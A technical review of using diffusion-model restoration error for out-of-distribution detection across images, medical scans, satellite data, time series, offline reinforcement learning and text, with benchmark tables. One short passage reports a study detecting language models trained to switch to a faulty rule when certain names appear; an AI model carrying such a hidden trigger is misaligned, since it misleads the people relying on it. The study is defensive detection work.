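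They measure sensitivity inside the network because later layers can weaken or cancel such differences before the output. In the two-sheet model with well-separated sheets, they construct a denoiser that is almost optimal on familiar data but whose output is, on average, more sensitive for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. An internal feature of the same denoiser is still more sensitive, on average, for unfamiliar inputs. Trained networks behaved similarly on the SVHN pairs. At one noise level, internal layers were clearly more sensitive to house numbers than to familiar photographs, while the output was about equally sensitive to both or less sensitive to house numbers.

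To measure sensitivity, Javid and colleagues shift the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along 32 random directions and record how the features change. They summarise the changes by the size of the three strongest patterns of response. Repeating this at three noise levels takes $3 \times 32 \times 2 = 192$ evaluations of the network. Computing restoration error at five noise levels takes five more.

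The detector also needs a layer, a choice of noise levels and a weight for combining the two scores, and Javid and colleagues set all of these with familiar images only:

- **Layer.** They rotate familiar images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flip them vertically, then choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals.
- **Noise levels.** They keep the three levels at which sensitivity varies least among familiar images, relative to its average.
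- **Weight.** They estimate from the altered images how much each score would shift on unfamiliar data, and from the originals how strongly the two scores are correlated. Restoration error gets a weight of 0.21 for the CIFAR-10 model and 0.51 for the CelebA model.

This procedure assumes that altered familiar images can reasonably substitute for unfamiliar ones, at least for choosing a layer. When Javid and colleagues instead chose the layer and noise levels using examples from one unfamiliar dataset, the mean AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

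### Scores without a fixed direction

A restoration score is inverted only because the tester assumed in advance that a higher score means a less familiar image. DiffPath, a detector by Heng and colleagues, does not assume this. It follows the deterministic path from clean image to noise in ten steps, recording the noise predicted at each step and how much the prediction changes between steps. It sums the first, second and third powers of both quantities, giving six numbers per image. The score is the density that a model fitted to familiar images assigns to these six numbers. Images with low density count as unfamiliar, whether their values are unusually high or low.

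The odd powers matter because they keep the sign of the changes. A simpler version that used only the size of the changes could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives (AUROC 0.500), while the six numbers gave an AUROC of 0.994.

DiffPath also doesn't need a diffusion model trained on the familiar data. On their own set of twelve pairs, Heng and colleagues obtained a mean AUROC of 0.931 with one model trained on faces and 0.850 with a model trained on ImageNet. An untrained network gave 0.501, so the statistics depend on some training. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 remained difficult, at 0.590 and 0.580.

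A tester could treat restoration error the same way and flag unusually low errors. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, the number of pixel values in a small colour image. If familiar numbers come from $N(0,1)$ and the noise has variance 1, the average error per number is almost always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.006 between inputs. Unfamiliar inputs from $N(0,0.25)$ average 0.31, far outside that range. Real photographs vary much more in how hard they are to restore, so the error ranges of familiar and unfamiliar photographs overlap. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, even a tester who knew that the one-step error tended to be lower for unfamiliar images, and reversed its sign, would get an AUROC of only 0.852.

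Two detectors from 2026 use other properties of a denoiser. SCOPED, by Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, uses a ratio between the log-density gradient that the denoiser estimates and the curvature of that density. GEPC, by Rouzoumka and colleagues, measures how consistently a denoiser responds to transformations of the image, such as rotation. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, SCOPED had a mean AUROC of 0.756 and GEPC had 0.784, both below the 0.817 of Graham and colleagues' DDPM-OOD.

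### The twelve-pair comparison

Javid and colleagues tested the detectors on 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images per pair. The table includes the two parts of DUO separately.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | One-step error | Sensitivity | DUO | EigenScore | DDPM-OOD | Lift, Map, Detect | DiffPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
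| CelebA / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 1.000 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 |
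| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.919 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.941 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 |
| **Mean** | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 |
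| Evaluations per image | | | 197 | 7,000 | 350 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Seconds per image | | | 0.28 | 9.48 | 3.62 | 190.85 | 0.29 |

Sensitivity works well on the two pairs where one-step error is strongly inverted, with AUROCs of 0.988 and 0.899. Theory doesn't guarantee this for simpler data, so the evidence is mainly experimental. Restoration error works better than sensitivity when the familiar data are house numbers (SVHN). DUO, which combines the two, has the highest mean in the table, but on CIFAR-100 against SVHN it did worse than both sensitivity alone and DDPM-OOD.

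For a model trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 and CelebA remain difficult to detect. The best score against CIFAR-10, DUO's 0.657, is too low for most uses. Against CelebA, DUO scored 0.544, barely above guessing. Restoration error alone reached 0.697, but sensitivity was no better than guessing at 0.501, and DUO's weighting favoured sensitivity. When the layer and noise levels were chosen using examples of faces, the score rose to 0.769. Without such examples, a tester could not have known that CelebA needed different settings.

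DiffPath had a high score of 0.887 on the same pair, but its diffusion model had been trained on CelebA, the kind of data that served as unfamiliar. The other detectors in the table did not have this advantage. Training on CelebA may also explain some of DiffPath's perfect scores when faces were the familiar data.

DUO takes about as long as DiffPath even though it evaluates the network nearly twenty times as often, because its shifted copies can run in parallel. GEPC was the fastest detector that Javid and colleagues timed, at 0.15 seconds and 16 evaluations per image.

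### Different results for the same detector

Published results for a detector can differ by more than the gaps between detectors in the table. These are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN:

| Detector | Original paper | Heng and colleagues | Shoushtari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, Map, Detect | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| DiffPath, trained on faces | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.729 |

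Javid and colleagues list the same figures as Shoushtari and colleagues for all three detectors on every pair. They follow the same protocol, and the figures appear to come from the same runs, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The two tests of Lift, Map, Detect differed in at least two ways. Liu and colleagues used a published diffusion model for CIFAR-10 and scored the full test sets. Shoushtari and colleagues ran the method's published code with diffusion models trained under a different scheme, EDM, and scored 500 test images of each kind. The smaller sample can't explain the difference of 0.171 between the two AUROC results, because the standard error of an AUROC near 0.82 is only about 0.013 with 500 images of each kind.

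The change of diffusion model is the more likely cause. Filling in a mask requires the visible part of the image to be exactly as noisy as the part the model is generating, and models trained under different schemes scale images and noise differently. But Lift, Map, Detect scored 0.834 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA in the rerun by Shoushtari and colleagues and 0.557 in the one by Heng and colleagues, so the new models were not simply worse for this detector.

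Heng and colleagues report 0.390 for DDPM-OOD, close to the 0.402 that Graham and colleagues obtained from squared error alone. On several other pairs, Heng and colleagues' results are also closer to the squared-error results than to the full detector's. The perceptual distance may have had little effect in their rerun, but this is only a guess, since they describe DDPM-OOD as using perceptual quality.

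How the images are prepared can matter even more. Heng and colleagues' ImageNet model takes images 64 pixels wide, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, and shrank CelebA images, which doesn't. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999. It fell to 0.502, about chance, when they shrank the faces to 32 pixels before enlarging both sets, which shows that the detector had been relying on the difference in blur.

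A similar problem may affect *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2025). Its detector, DiffPathV2, computes six statistics, similar to DiffPath's, from the error in the predicted noise, and gives more weight to regions where the summed noise predictions look least like the image. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.994 with a model trained on faces and 0.001 with one trained on ImageNet. Javid and colleagues obtained 0.535 with a model trained on faces.

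An AUROC of 0.001 means that the detector separated the two sets almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. This is very surprising because both sets are small photographs so alike that most detectors can hardly separate them. Abdi and colleagues also tested a likelihood computed from restoration errors, which scored 1.000 on the same pair with the ImageNet model and 0.000 with the face model. Since two different methods reached both extremes, a difference in how the images were processed seems a more likely explanation than a difference in what they show.

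DiffPath's results on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs 64 pixels wide, call for similar caution. When Javid and colleagues used these photographs as unfamiliar data, DiffPath scored 0.993 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for CIFAR-100, but only 0.554 and 0.475 when the unfamiliar data came from the other CIFAR set. TinyImageNet photographs have to be shrunk to CIFAR's width of 32 pixels, so DiffPath may be detecting the shrinking. Shrinking 32-pixel copies of both sets in the same way before scoring them would test this.

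## How well does the score work beyond small benchmark images?

Beyond small benchmark images, restoration error performs anywhere from almost perfectly to worse than guessing. It easily distinguishes a chest X-ray from a head scan but does poorly at distinguishing an abnormal blood cell from a normal one. Three properties of the data seem to explain much of the difference: how much of the input is unusual, how closely the intact part determines the damaged part, and how varied the familiar data are.

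### Medical images

The score works best at recognising a medical scan of the wrong kind. Graham and colleagues used MedNIST, which has 10,000 images of each of six kinds: X-rays of hands and chests, CT scans of abdomens, chests and heads, and MRI scans of breasts. They trained a diffusion model on each kind and tested it against the other five, using their full detector with 100 noise levels, squared error and LPIPS. Every model had an AUROC of at least 0.993, both at the original width of 64 pixels and after they enlarged the images to 128 pixels.

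Simpler detectors also did well at the original size: a plain autoencoder scored between 0.895 and 0.994, and a single restoration from one noise level scored between 0.877 and 0.990. This is a favourable case for restoration because a scan of the wrong body part is unusual in almost every part of the image, while familiar scans of one kind look much alike. Graham and colleagues suggest that restoration also does well because the model can still restore larger images after stronger noise, so more of the 100 restorations of a familiar image stay close to the original.

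Disease is slightly harder to detect than an image from a different collection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested both tasks on six image collections, including blood cells, skin lesions, tissue samples and chest X-rays. In the near-OOD test, the unfamiliar images belonged to classes left out of training, such as diseased lungs for a model trained on healthy ones. In the far-OOD test, they came from the other collections. A restoration detector, which used a diffusion model conditioned on healthy images and combined pixel and perceptual distances, had a mean AUROC of 0.758 on the near-OOD test and 0.774 on the far-OOD test.

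Surprisingly, the second figure is hardly higher, even though images from another collection look completely different. On two collections, the far-OOD score was even the lower of the two. With healthy chest X-rays as the familiar data, the detector scored 0.826 against pneumonia but only 0.728 against the other collections. Differences in how simple the images are could help explain this, as they do for house numbers.

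Abdi and colleagues' detector scores the path from image to noise, as DiffPath does, instead of restoring the image. With only five steps, it averaged 0.833 on the near-OOD test and 0.937 on the far-OOD test, and took 55 milliseconds per image compared with 940 for restoration. They ran the restoration baseline themselves and left out Graham and colleagues' detector, so the comparison doesn't show how well the best restoration score would do. But it suggests that the MedNIST results won't carry over to every collection of medical images.

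The score works even less well on images of single cells. In *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology*, Chatterjee, Sivakumar and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained diffusion models on images of single normal white blood cells. They added noise up to an intermediate level, removed it step by step, and scored each cell by mean squared error. For bone marrow, the familiar cells were typical lymphocytes and the unfamiliar ones came from seven rarer groups. For blood, the familiar cells were mature white cells and the unfamiliar ones were immature or of other types. Wyatt and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.633 on bone marrow and 0.694 on blood.

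Part of the difficulty is that rotating an image changes its score, although a cell's orientation has no diagnostic meaning. Chatterjee and colleagues tried averaging the errors over eight rotated and mirrored views, transforming the added noise along with the image. They also tried building the same symmetry into the network. Averaging raised the AUROC on bone marrow to 0.684 but lowered it on blood to 0.678. The best symmetric network raised both, to 0.679 on bone marrow and 0.720 on blood. Some of the gain may come from the type of noise, since they describe using Gaussian noise in their own models and simplex noise in the baseline.

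A specialist can inspect only a small share of the cells on a slide, so which cells score highest matters more than the AUROC. The bone-marrow test had 8,269 cells, 396 of them abnormal. The 400 highest-scoring cells included 57 abnormal ones with the baseline and 78 with averaging, compared with about 19 in a random 400. The score therefore helps somewhat in deciding where to look first, but even with averaging, the top 400 would leave out about four-fifths of the abnormal cells.

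Coarse (simplex) noise worked very well on brain scans but did not help on images of blood and bone marrow cells. Chatterjee and colleagues ran another diffusion detector, THOR, with simplex noise and with Gaussian noise. On bone marrow it scored 0.404 with simplex noise and 0.541 with Gaussian noise, and on blood it scored 0.544 and 0.582. Simplex noise may suit these images poorly because it is designed to hide large structures, while the signs of disease in a cell are small changes in and around its nucleus.

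### Satellite images

In their flood study, Le Bellier and Audebert use models trained on pre-flood images of Germany or Louisiana. They test the same models on three tasks: telling pre-flood images from post-flood ones, recognising flooded roads or buildings, and recognising images from the other region. Using the same models makes it easier to see how the kind of unfamiliar data changes the result.

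The table gives AUROCs for each region's own model. ODEED is the multi-step method described earlier.

| Score | Before / after, Germany | Before / after, Louisiana | Dry / flooded, Germany | Dry / flooded, Louisiana | Germany / Louisiana | Louisiana / Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.579 | 0.685 | 0.849 | 0.283 |
| One step, squared error | 0.288 | 0.422 | 0.685 | 0.734 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
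| One step, LPIPS | 0.745 | 0.909 | 0.605 | 0.768 | 0.796 | 0.821 |
| ODEED, squared error | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.836 | 0.869 | 0.412 | 0.609 |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 0.879 | 0.945 | 0.753 | 0.641 | 0.543 | 0.683 |

One-step squared error gives inversions similar to those between CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The model trained on images of Germany restored images of Louisiana worse than images of Germany, as hoped, but the model trained on Louisiana also restored the German images better. The German images were apparently easier for either model to restore. Images taken after the flood also tended to have lower errors than images taken before it. Using the perceptual distance removed the inversion in all three cases.

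ODEED was best at telling before images from after images when it used LPIPS, and best at finding floods when it used squared error. Le Bellier and Audebert point out that the before and after images differ in overall appearance, while a flood changes only part of a scene. A score that works for one kind of change can therefore be a poor choice for another.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.836 still misses many floods. If the threshold accepts 95 per cent of the dry images, the best detector misses 33 per cent of the flooded images in Germany and 43 per cent in Louisiana. The true figures may be somewhat better, because a flooded field is labelled dry if no road or building is under water.

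Le Bellier and Audebert also swapped the two models. The German model distinguished Louisiana images taken before the flood from those taken after it as well as Louisiana's own model did, with an AUROC of 0.946 compared with 0.945. Errors rose for both sets of images, so the ranking was preserved but the threshold would have to change. The swap reduced the AUROC for recognising floods in Germany more, from 0.836 to 0.700. When Germany was the familiar region, a detector that compared the features of a network trained to mark roads and buildings was better at detecting a change of region than any restoration score, with an AUROC of 0.936.

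### Time series

Anomalies in a time series are often brief, so the detector restores a window of the series and scores each moment separately to find when the anomaly happened. In *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Obata, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary diffusion models do this badly because Gaussian noise also damages the normal parts. A model can't always recover a sharp but normal peak, and its errors there can hide the anomaly.

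Their detector, AnomalyFilter, makes two changes:

- **In training,** each value receives noise only with a fixed probability. The network has to predict the noise where there is some and zero where there is none, so it learns to leave clean values alone.
- **At test time,** the detector adds no noise, either at the start or between steps. It scales the input down as if for a noisy copy and then runs the usual denoising steps.

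The earlier example with familiar numbers from $N(0,1)$ and noise of variance 1 can illustrate both changes. The ordinary denoiser halves whatever it receives. If only half of the training numbers receive noise, the best prediction of the noise in a number $y$ is

$$\hat\varepsilon(y) = \pi(y)\,\frac{y}{2},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that $y$ received noise. This probability is 0.48 at $y = 1$ and 0.87 at $y = 3$, since extreme numbers are more likely to be noisy. The denoiser subtracts $\hat\varepsilon(y)$, so it changes the ordinary number much less than the extreme one.

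| Noise in training | Noise at test time | Squared error at 1 | Squared error at 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every number | Yes | 0.50 | 2.50 | 5 |
| On every number | No | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 |
| On half of the numbers | No | 0.057 | 1.70 | 30 |

The error at 3 falls, but the error at 1 falls much further, so the extreme number stands out more.

Obata and colleagues found the same pattern on real data, using five collections that included measurements from computer servers. The familiar data were unlabelled training series that they assumed to be mostly normal, and the unfamiliar data were the anomalous stretches in test series. On one collection, the UCR archive, an ordinary diffusion model had a mean squared error of 0.0170 on normal parts and 0.0357 on anomalies, a ratio of about 2. AnomalyFilter lowered these errors to 0.0008 and 0.0108, a ratio of about 14.

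The recommended detection metric is a variant of the area under the precision-recall curve that tolerates small timing errors. Averaged over the five collections, it was 0.284 for the ordinary diffusion model. Masking the training noise without changing the test lowered it to 0.257, and leaving out the test noise without masking the training noise raised it to 0.350. Making both changes raised it to 0.471. Masked training doesn't help if the tester adds noise to every value, because the network was trained on inputs with some clean values.

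These results seem to contradict the usual advice to damage the input at test time, but the advice may still hold for other models. Obata and colleagues also tested a denoising autoencoder with the same architecture, which averaged 0.422 with noise at test time and 0.403 without. On the UCR archive, it did slightly better than AnomalyFilter, at 0.252 compared with 0.238. Each UCR series contains a single anomaly, and AnomalyFilter's highest score fell inside it in only 40 per cent of the series.

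### Control

An agent that learns by offline reinforcement learning has only a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try anything out. Its estimate of how good an action is can be far too high if the action is missing from the log, since no recorded outcome corrects it. *Beyond Penalization* presents a method called DOSER, which uses restoration error to find such actions:

1. Train one diffusion model on the logged actions, with the state in which each action occurred as an extra input. Train a second model on the states alone.
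2. Add noise to an action the agent is considering, restore it in one step with the state left intact, and measure the distance from the original action.
3. If the distance is above the threshold, use a learned model of the environment to predict the next state, and score that state with the second diffusion model.
4. If the next state is unfamiliar, or looks worse than the one the best familiar action would lead to, push the action's estimated value towards the lowest possible value. Otherwise, push it towards a target that includes a bonus for the predicted gain.

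The score therefore only selects actions for a closer look. An unfamiliar action can still be good, and penalising every unfamiliar action would discourage the agent from improving on the logged actions.

The direct evidence for detection comes from synthetic actions. On 5,000 familiar and 5,000 synthetic actions, the AUROC was 0.964 when the synthetic actions had a noise scale of 0.5, 0.998 at a scale of 1 and 1.000 at a scale of 5. The threshold flagged 58 per cent of the synthetic actions at the smallest scale, 97 per cent at the middle one and all of them at the largest. It also flagged 43 familiar actions at each scale. An agent's real mistakes may be less random than these synthetic actions, which would make them harder to detect.

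The detector's effect on the agent's behaviour is less clear. On nine logs from simulated walking and running robots, DOSER had a mean normalised score of 93.2. A version that penalised every flagged action equally averaged 91.6. SVR, an earlier method that also applies a uniform penalty but models the logged actions with a variational autoencoder, averaged 91.4. The methods differ in other ways too, but the gap is small, so there is little reason to credit diffusion-based detection with a large gain.

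The threshold also depended on how varied the log was. The paper uses the 99th percentile of the training errors for varied logs but the 80th for several narrow ones, which flags a fifth of the training actions. At that level, a flag mainly makes the agent more cautious and is weak evidence that an action is missing from the log.

### Language models

At least one study has tested restoration error on text. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Diffusion Influence Pretrained Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Data?*, turned the pretrained language model RoBERTa into a denoiser. Their detector represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, adds Gaussian noise to the lists, and uses the model to restore them. The score is the average loss per token, which combines the squared error with a penalty for giving the right token a low probability.

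The familiar texts came from one of four collections: short questions, sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews, or newsgroup posts. The unfamiliar texts came from the others and from four more collections. The detector was more accurate than the alternatives on most datasets, by up to 18 percentage points. One alternative was also a restoration score, the loss of a masked language model, which fills in hidden words.

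The absolute gap in loss between familiar questions and unfamiliar sentences was widest under fairly strong noise, at about $t = 700$ to 800, where the model could restore only very common words even in familiar questions. Longer training widened the gap at this level by lowering the loss on familiar questions and raising it on unfamiliar sentences.

However, the score depended heavily on length. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on full-length film reviews, short sentences had losses up to 155 times as high as long ones. Losses were also high for short sentences from film reviews, which they did not count as unfamiliar. A model trained on newsgroup posts restored unfamiliar long film reviews almost perfectly. A tester would therefore need to compare texts of similar length, or risk detecting differences in length instead of content.

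Restoration can also be applied to *activations*, the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model card *Steering Denoiser* describes a denoiser built to clean up Gemma 2 2B's activations after someone had altered them to steer the model's behaviour. The denoiser did not help, and with stronger steering it made the output less coherent. This tested only repair, so it gives no evidence about whether restoration error can detect out-of-distribution activations.

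Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detection on activations using scores other than restoration error, such as the Mahalanobis distance. They trained models to answer normally when some names appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when others did. Their best detector with access to unlabelled test data had a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Neither their paper nor the Gemma model card reports whether restoration error can identify unfamiliar activations.

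### Context, size and variety

Comparisons between fields can't show what makes restoration error work, because the models, distance measures and noise levels all differ. Some experiments within a single study give better evidence.

Familiar text can have a high restoration error when the context doesn't determine the missing part, as Wang and colleagues' examples show. At $t = 400$, their model restored a familiar question about when Idaho became a state as a plausible question about Montana, with a loss of 0.59. An unfamiliar sentence praising a film's soccer scenes had a loss of only 0.30 at the same noise level. Nothing else in the first question identifies Idaho, so even an ideal model would have to guess once the noise has hidden the name. DOSER has an advantage here because it leaves the agent's state intact. If the log comes from a consistent agent, the state largely determines the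 action, and a different action leads to a clear error.

Le Bellier and Audebert tested the score on larger images by using it to detect clouds in satellite images. They used a diffusion model trained on cloud-free images and counted images with more than 10 per cent cloud cover as out-of-distribution. One-step squared error had an AUROC of 0.851 and tended to rise with cloud cover, with an R² of 0.49 for a straight-line fit. Average brightness, which needs no model, did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.883 and an R² of 0.58. The error did better only at a strict threshold. When 95 per cent of clear images were accepted, it missed 29 per cent of the cloudy ones, compared with 42 per cent for brightness.

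The effect of variety is clearest in text. Wang and colleagues took models trained on different collections and tested them on the same unfamiliar image captions, at $t = 500$. The average loss on the captions was 1.68 for a model trained on about 4,900 short questions and 0.16 for one trained on about 67,000 sentences from film reviews. The film-review model also correctly restored 631 tokens that never occurred in its training data, compared with 4 for the question model. Its training collection was also much larger, so variety may not be the only cause. Still, what a model learns from varied data can carry over to unfamiliar inputs and leave little error to detect.

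## What does a high or low score establish in use?

An AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, but a detector in use has to accept or reject each one. The builder needs a threshold, and anyone who receives an alarm needs to know how often alarms are right and what besides an out-of-distribution input could have caused them.

### Setting the threshold

Practitioners usually set the threshold at the $k$-th highest score among $n$ held-out familiar inputs. A new familiar input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. Its score exceeds the threshold if it ranks in the top $k$, so the chance of a false alarm is $k/(n+1)$, however the scores are distributed. With 200 held-out images and $k = 10$, that chance is about 5 per cent.

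This figure is an average over possible calibration sets. With 200 images, the true false-alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so for any one set it could easily be 3 or 7 per cent. With 2,000 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

Training images cannot replace the calibration set, because a network can restore them from memory. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, work out what the best possible denoiser does when the data consist only of the training examples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. It returns their weighted average,

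$$D(x_t) = \sum_i r_i\, x_i, \qquad r_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \alpha_t x_i\|^2}{2\beta_t^2}\right),$$

where the weights $r_i$ add up to 1. As the noise weakens, nearly all the weight goes to the training example closest to the input. If the training numbers are $-1.2$, $0.1$ and $0.9$, each of them comes back almost unchanged, but a new familiar number such as 0.6 comes back as 0.9, with a squared error of 0.09. A threshold based on the training errors would be close to zero and would flag nearly every new familiar number.

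Real networks memorise less completely, but they can still score much lower on training images than on new normal images. Zhang measured this gap for DeCo-Diff, the factory-inspection model described earlier, whose developers had kept 362 normal photographs out of training. The 99.9th percentile of the model's anomaly map averaged 8.4 on normal training images, 22.3 on the held-out images and 24.4 on normal test images. A limit based on the training images would have been about a third of the right size, while one based on the held-out images would have been nearly right. Dinomaly, a detector that restores a network's features instead of the image, had a smaller gap, averaging 5.4 on training images and 7.5 on test images.

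A detector can rank inputs just as well despite a gap in the size of its scores. When Zhang trained SurvAD's second network on held-out normal images instead of seen ones, precision in locating defects rose by only 0.4 points, and the 95 per cent interval included zero. But the false-alarm rate depends directly on the size of the scores, so the threshold has to be set on held-out data even where a second network can be trained without it.

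It is also safer to set the threshold on images that aren't used to set anything else. Javid and colleagues, for example, already use a set of familiar images to set up DUO. If a builder also sets the threshold on those images, their scores may vary slightly less than those of new familiar images, because the builder chose the settings to make those scores stable.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the familiar ones.

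| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16 per cent) are correct, so someone who follows up every alarm checks about six inputs for each unfamiliar one they find. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag less than 1 per cent of familiar inputs while still flagging 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

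This imaginary detector is also better than most real ones. Its AUROC is 0.99 if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. DUO averaged an AUROC of 0.897 over twelve pairs of image sets. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch 56 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs while raising the same 495 false alarms, so only one alarm in ten would be correct.

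For this reason, *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) also reports the share of AI-generated images that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 5 per cent of real images. One published detector had an average precision of 0.744 on images from the generator Kandinsky 2.1, where guessing would give about 0.5, but it caught only 29 per cent of those images at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

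### Low error in images made by AI

Detectors of AI-generated images often use nearly the same measurement as OOD detectors but interpret it differently. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that a diffusion model restores generated images better than real photographs. Its detector, DIRE, runs an image along the model's deterministic path to noise and back, takes the difference at every pixel, and passes the resulting map to a classifier trained on maps from real and generated images. A generated image already resembles what diffusion models produce, so the round trip should change it little. A real photograph should change more, because the model moves it towards its own kind of output.

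The restoration model was trained on photographs of bedrooms, and the real test images included bedroom photographs. An OOD detector should give these familiar photographs low scores. Instead, their expected error is higher than that of generated images, which come from a different distribution. *LaRE²* (2024) reports the same tendency for a single denoising step, which is closer to the usual restoration score.

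The early evidence for DIRE was seriously flawed because the classifiers had learned to recognise the file format. Ricker and colleagues found that, in the published data, the difference maps of real images were stored as JPEGs, which lose some detail, and those of generated images as PNGs, which lose none. When they converted the PNGs to JPEGs at the same quality and changed nothing else, the classifiers labelled almost every image as real, and their accuracy fell from at least 99.6 per cent to about 50 per cent.

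That result discredits those classifiers, but not the idea that generated images are easier to restore. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) later retrained DIRE in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*. Its accuracy averaged 99.4 per cent when the generated training images came from ADM, the kind of model that also did the restoring. When they came from another generator, Kandinsky 3, and the training set was a quarter of the size, accuracy averaged 93.0 per cent and fell to 73.5 per cent on one set of generated bedrooms. Even the high accuracies are weak evidence about the size of the error, because the classifier receives the whole difference map and can use any pattern in it.

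AEROBLADE, the detector that Ricker and colleagues propose, relies only on the size of the restoration error. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture and then expand it with the decoder half of an autoencoder. AEROBLADE passes an image through several such autoencoders without adding noise, and takes the smallest perceptual distance between the input and any of the outputs. On seven generators, it caught between 96 and 99.9 per cent of generated images at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

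The result depends on which autoencoder is used. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision was 0.992 with that generator's own autoencoder and 0.716 with the one from Stable Diffusion 2. A low error is therefore evidence that a particular decoder, or a similar one, produced the image. But plain image content can also cause a low error, even in real photographs. Ricker and colleagues warn that their method has more trouble with simple generated images, such as logos.

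Later tests of AEROBLADE were much less favourable. Qi and colleagues report average accuracies between 51.6 and 54.0 per cent, and *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) lists 50.0 per cent for all ten generators it covers, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to GPT Image-2. If the test sets were half real and half generated, a detector that gave every image the same label would score exactly 50 per cent. The threshold may therefore have failed rather than the ranking, especially since Ricker and colleagues obtained an average precision of 0.994 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Qi and colleagues used a default threshold of 0.5 for every earlier detector and did not calibrate one on real images, so their accuracies also don't show which of the two failed.

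Better generators make it harder for any threshold to separate generated images from real ones. Qi and colleagues attribute a generated image's restoration error to random disturbance alone, and a real image's error to the same disturbance plus its distance from the nearest image the model can produce. As models improve, that distance shrinks and the two errors converge. They try to remove the disturbance by subtracting the error of a second restoration, much as Projection Regret does. Adding a classifier trained on these differences to the original one raised average accuracy from 93.0 to 94.6 per cent in the Kandinsky 3 experiment. If a generator reproduced the distribution of real photographs perfectly, its images would count as familiar, and no score computed from the image could separate them from real ones.

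### Low error in images the model has already seen

A low error can also mean that the model has memorised the input. *Membership inference* is the task of deciding whether an item was in a model's training set. *Critical windows* (2024) describes a test that is almost the same as an OOD detector, except that it classifies an image as a training image if its average error is below the threshold. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) treats several earlier tests as versions of one scheme, which uses the distance between the model's prediction and a target as evidence of membership.

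These tests can identify a large share of the training images with few false alarms. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) tested models of faces and medical images. Using errors at weak noise, it identified up to 100 per cent of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, although larger training sets made the task harder. On CIFAR-10, the test by Do and Alabi identified 50.8 per cent of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for the strongest earlier test.

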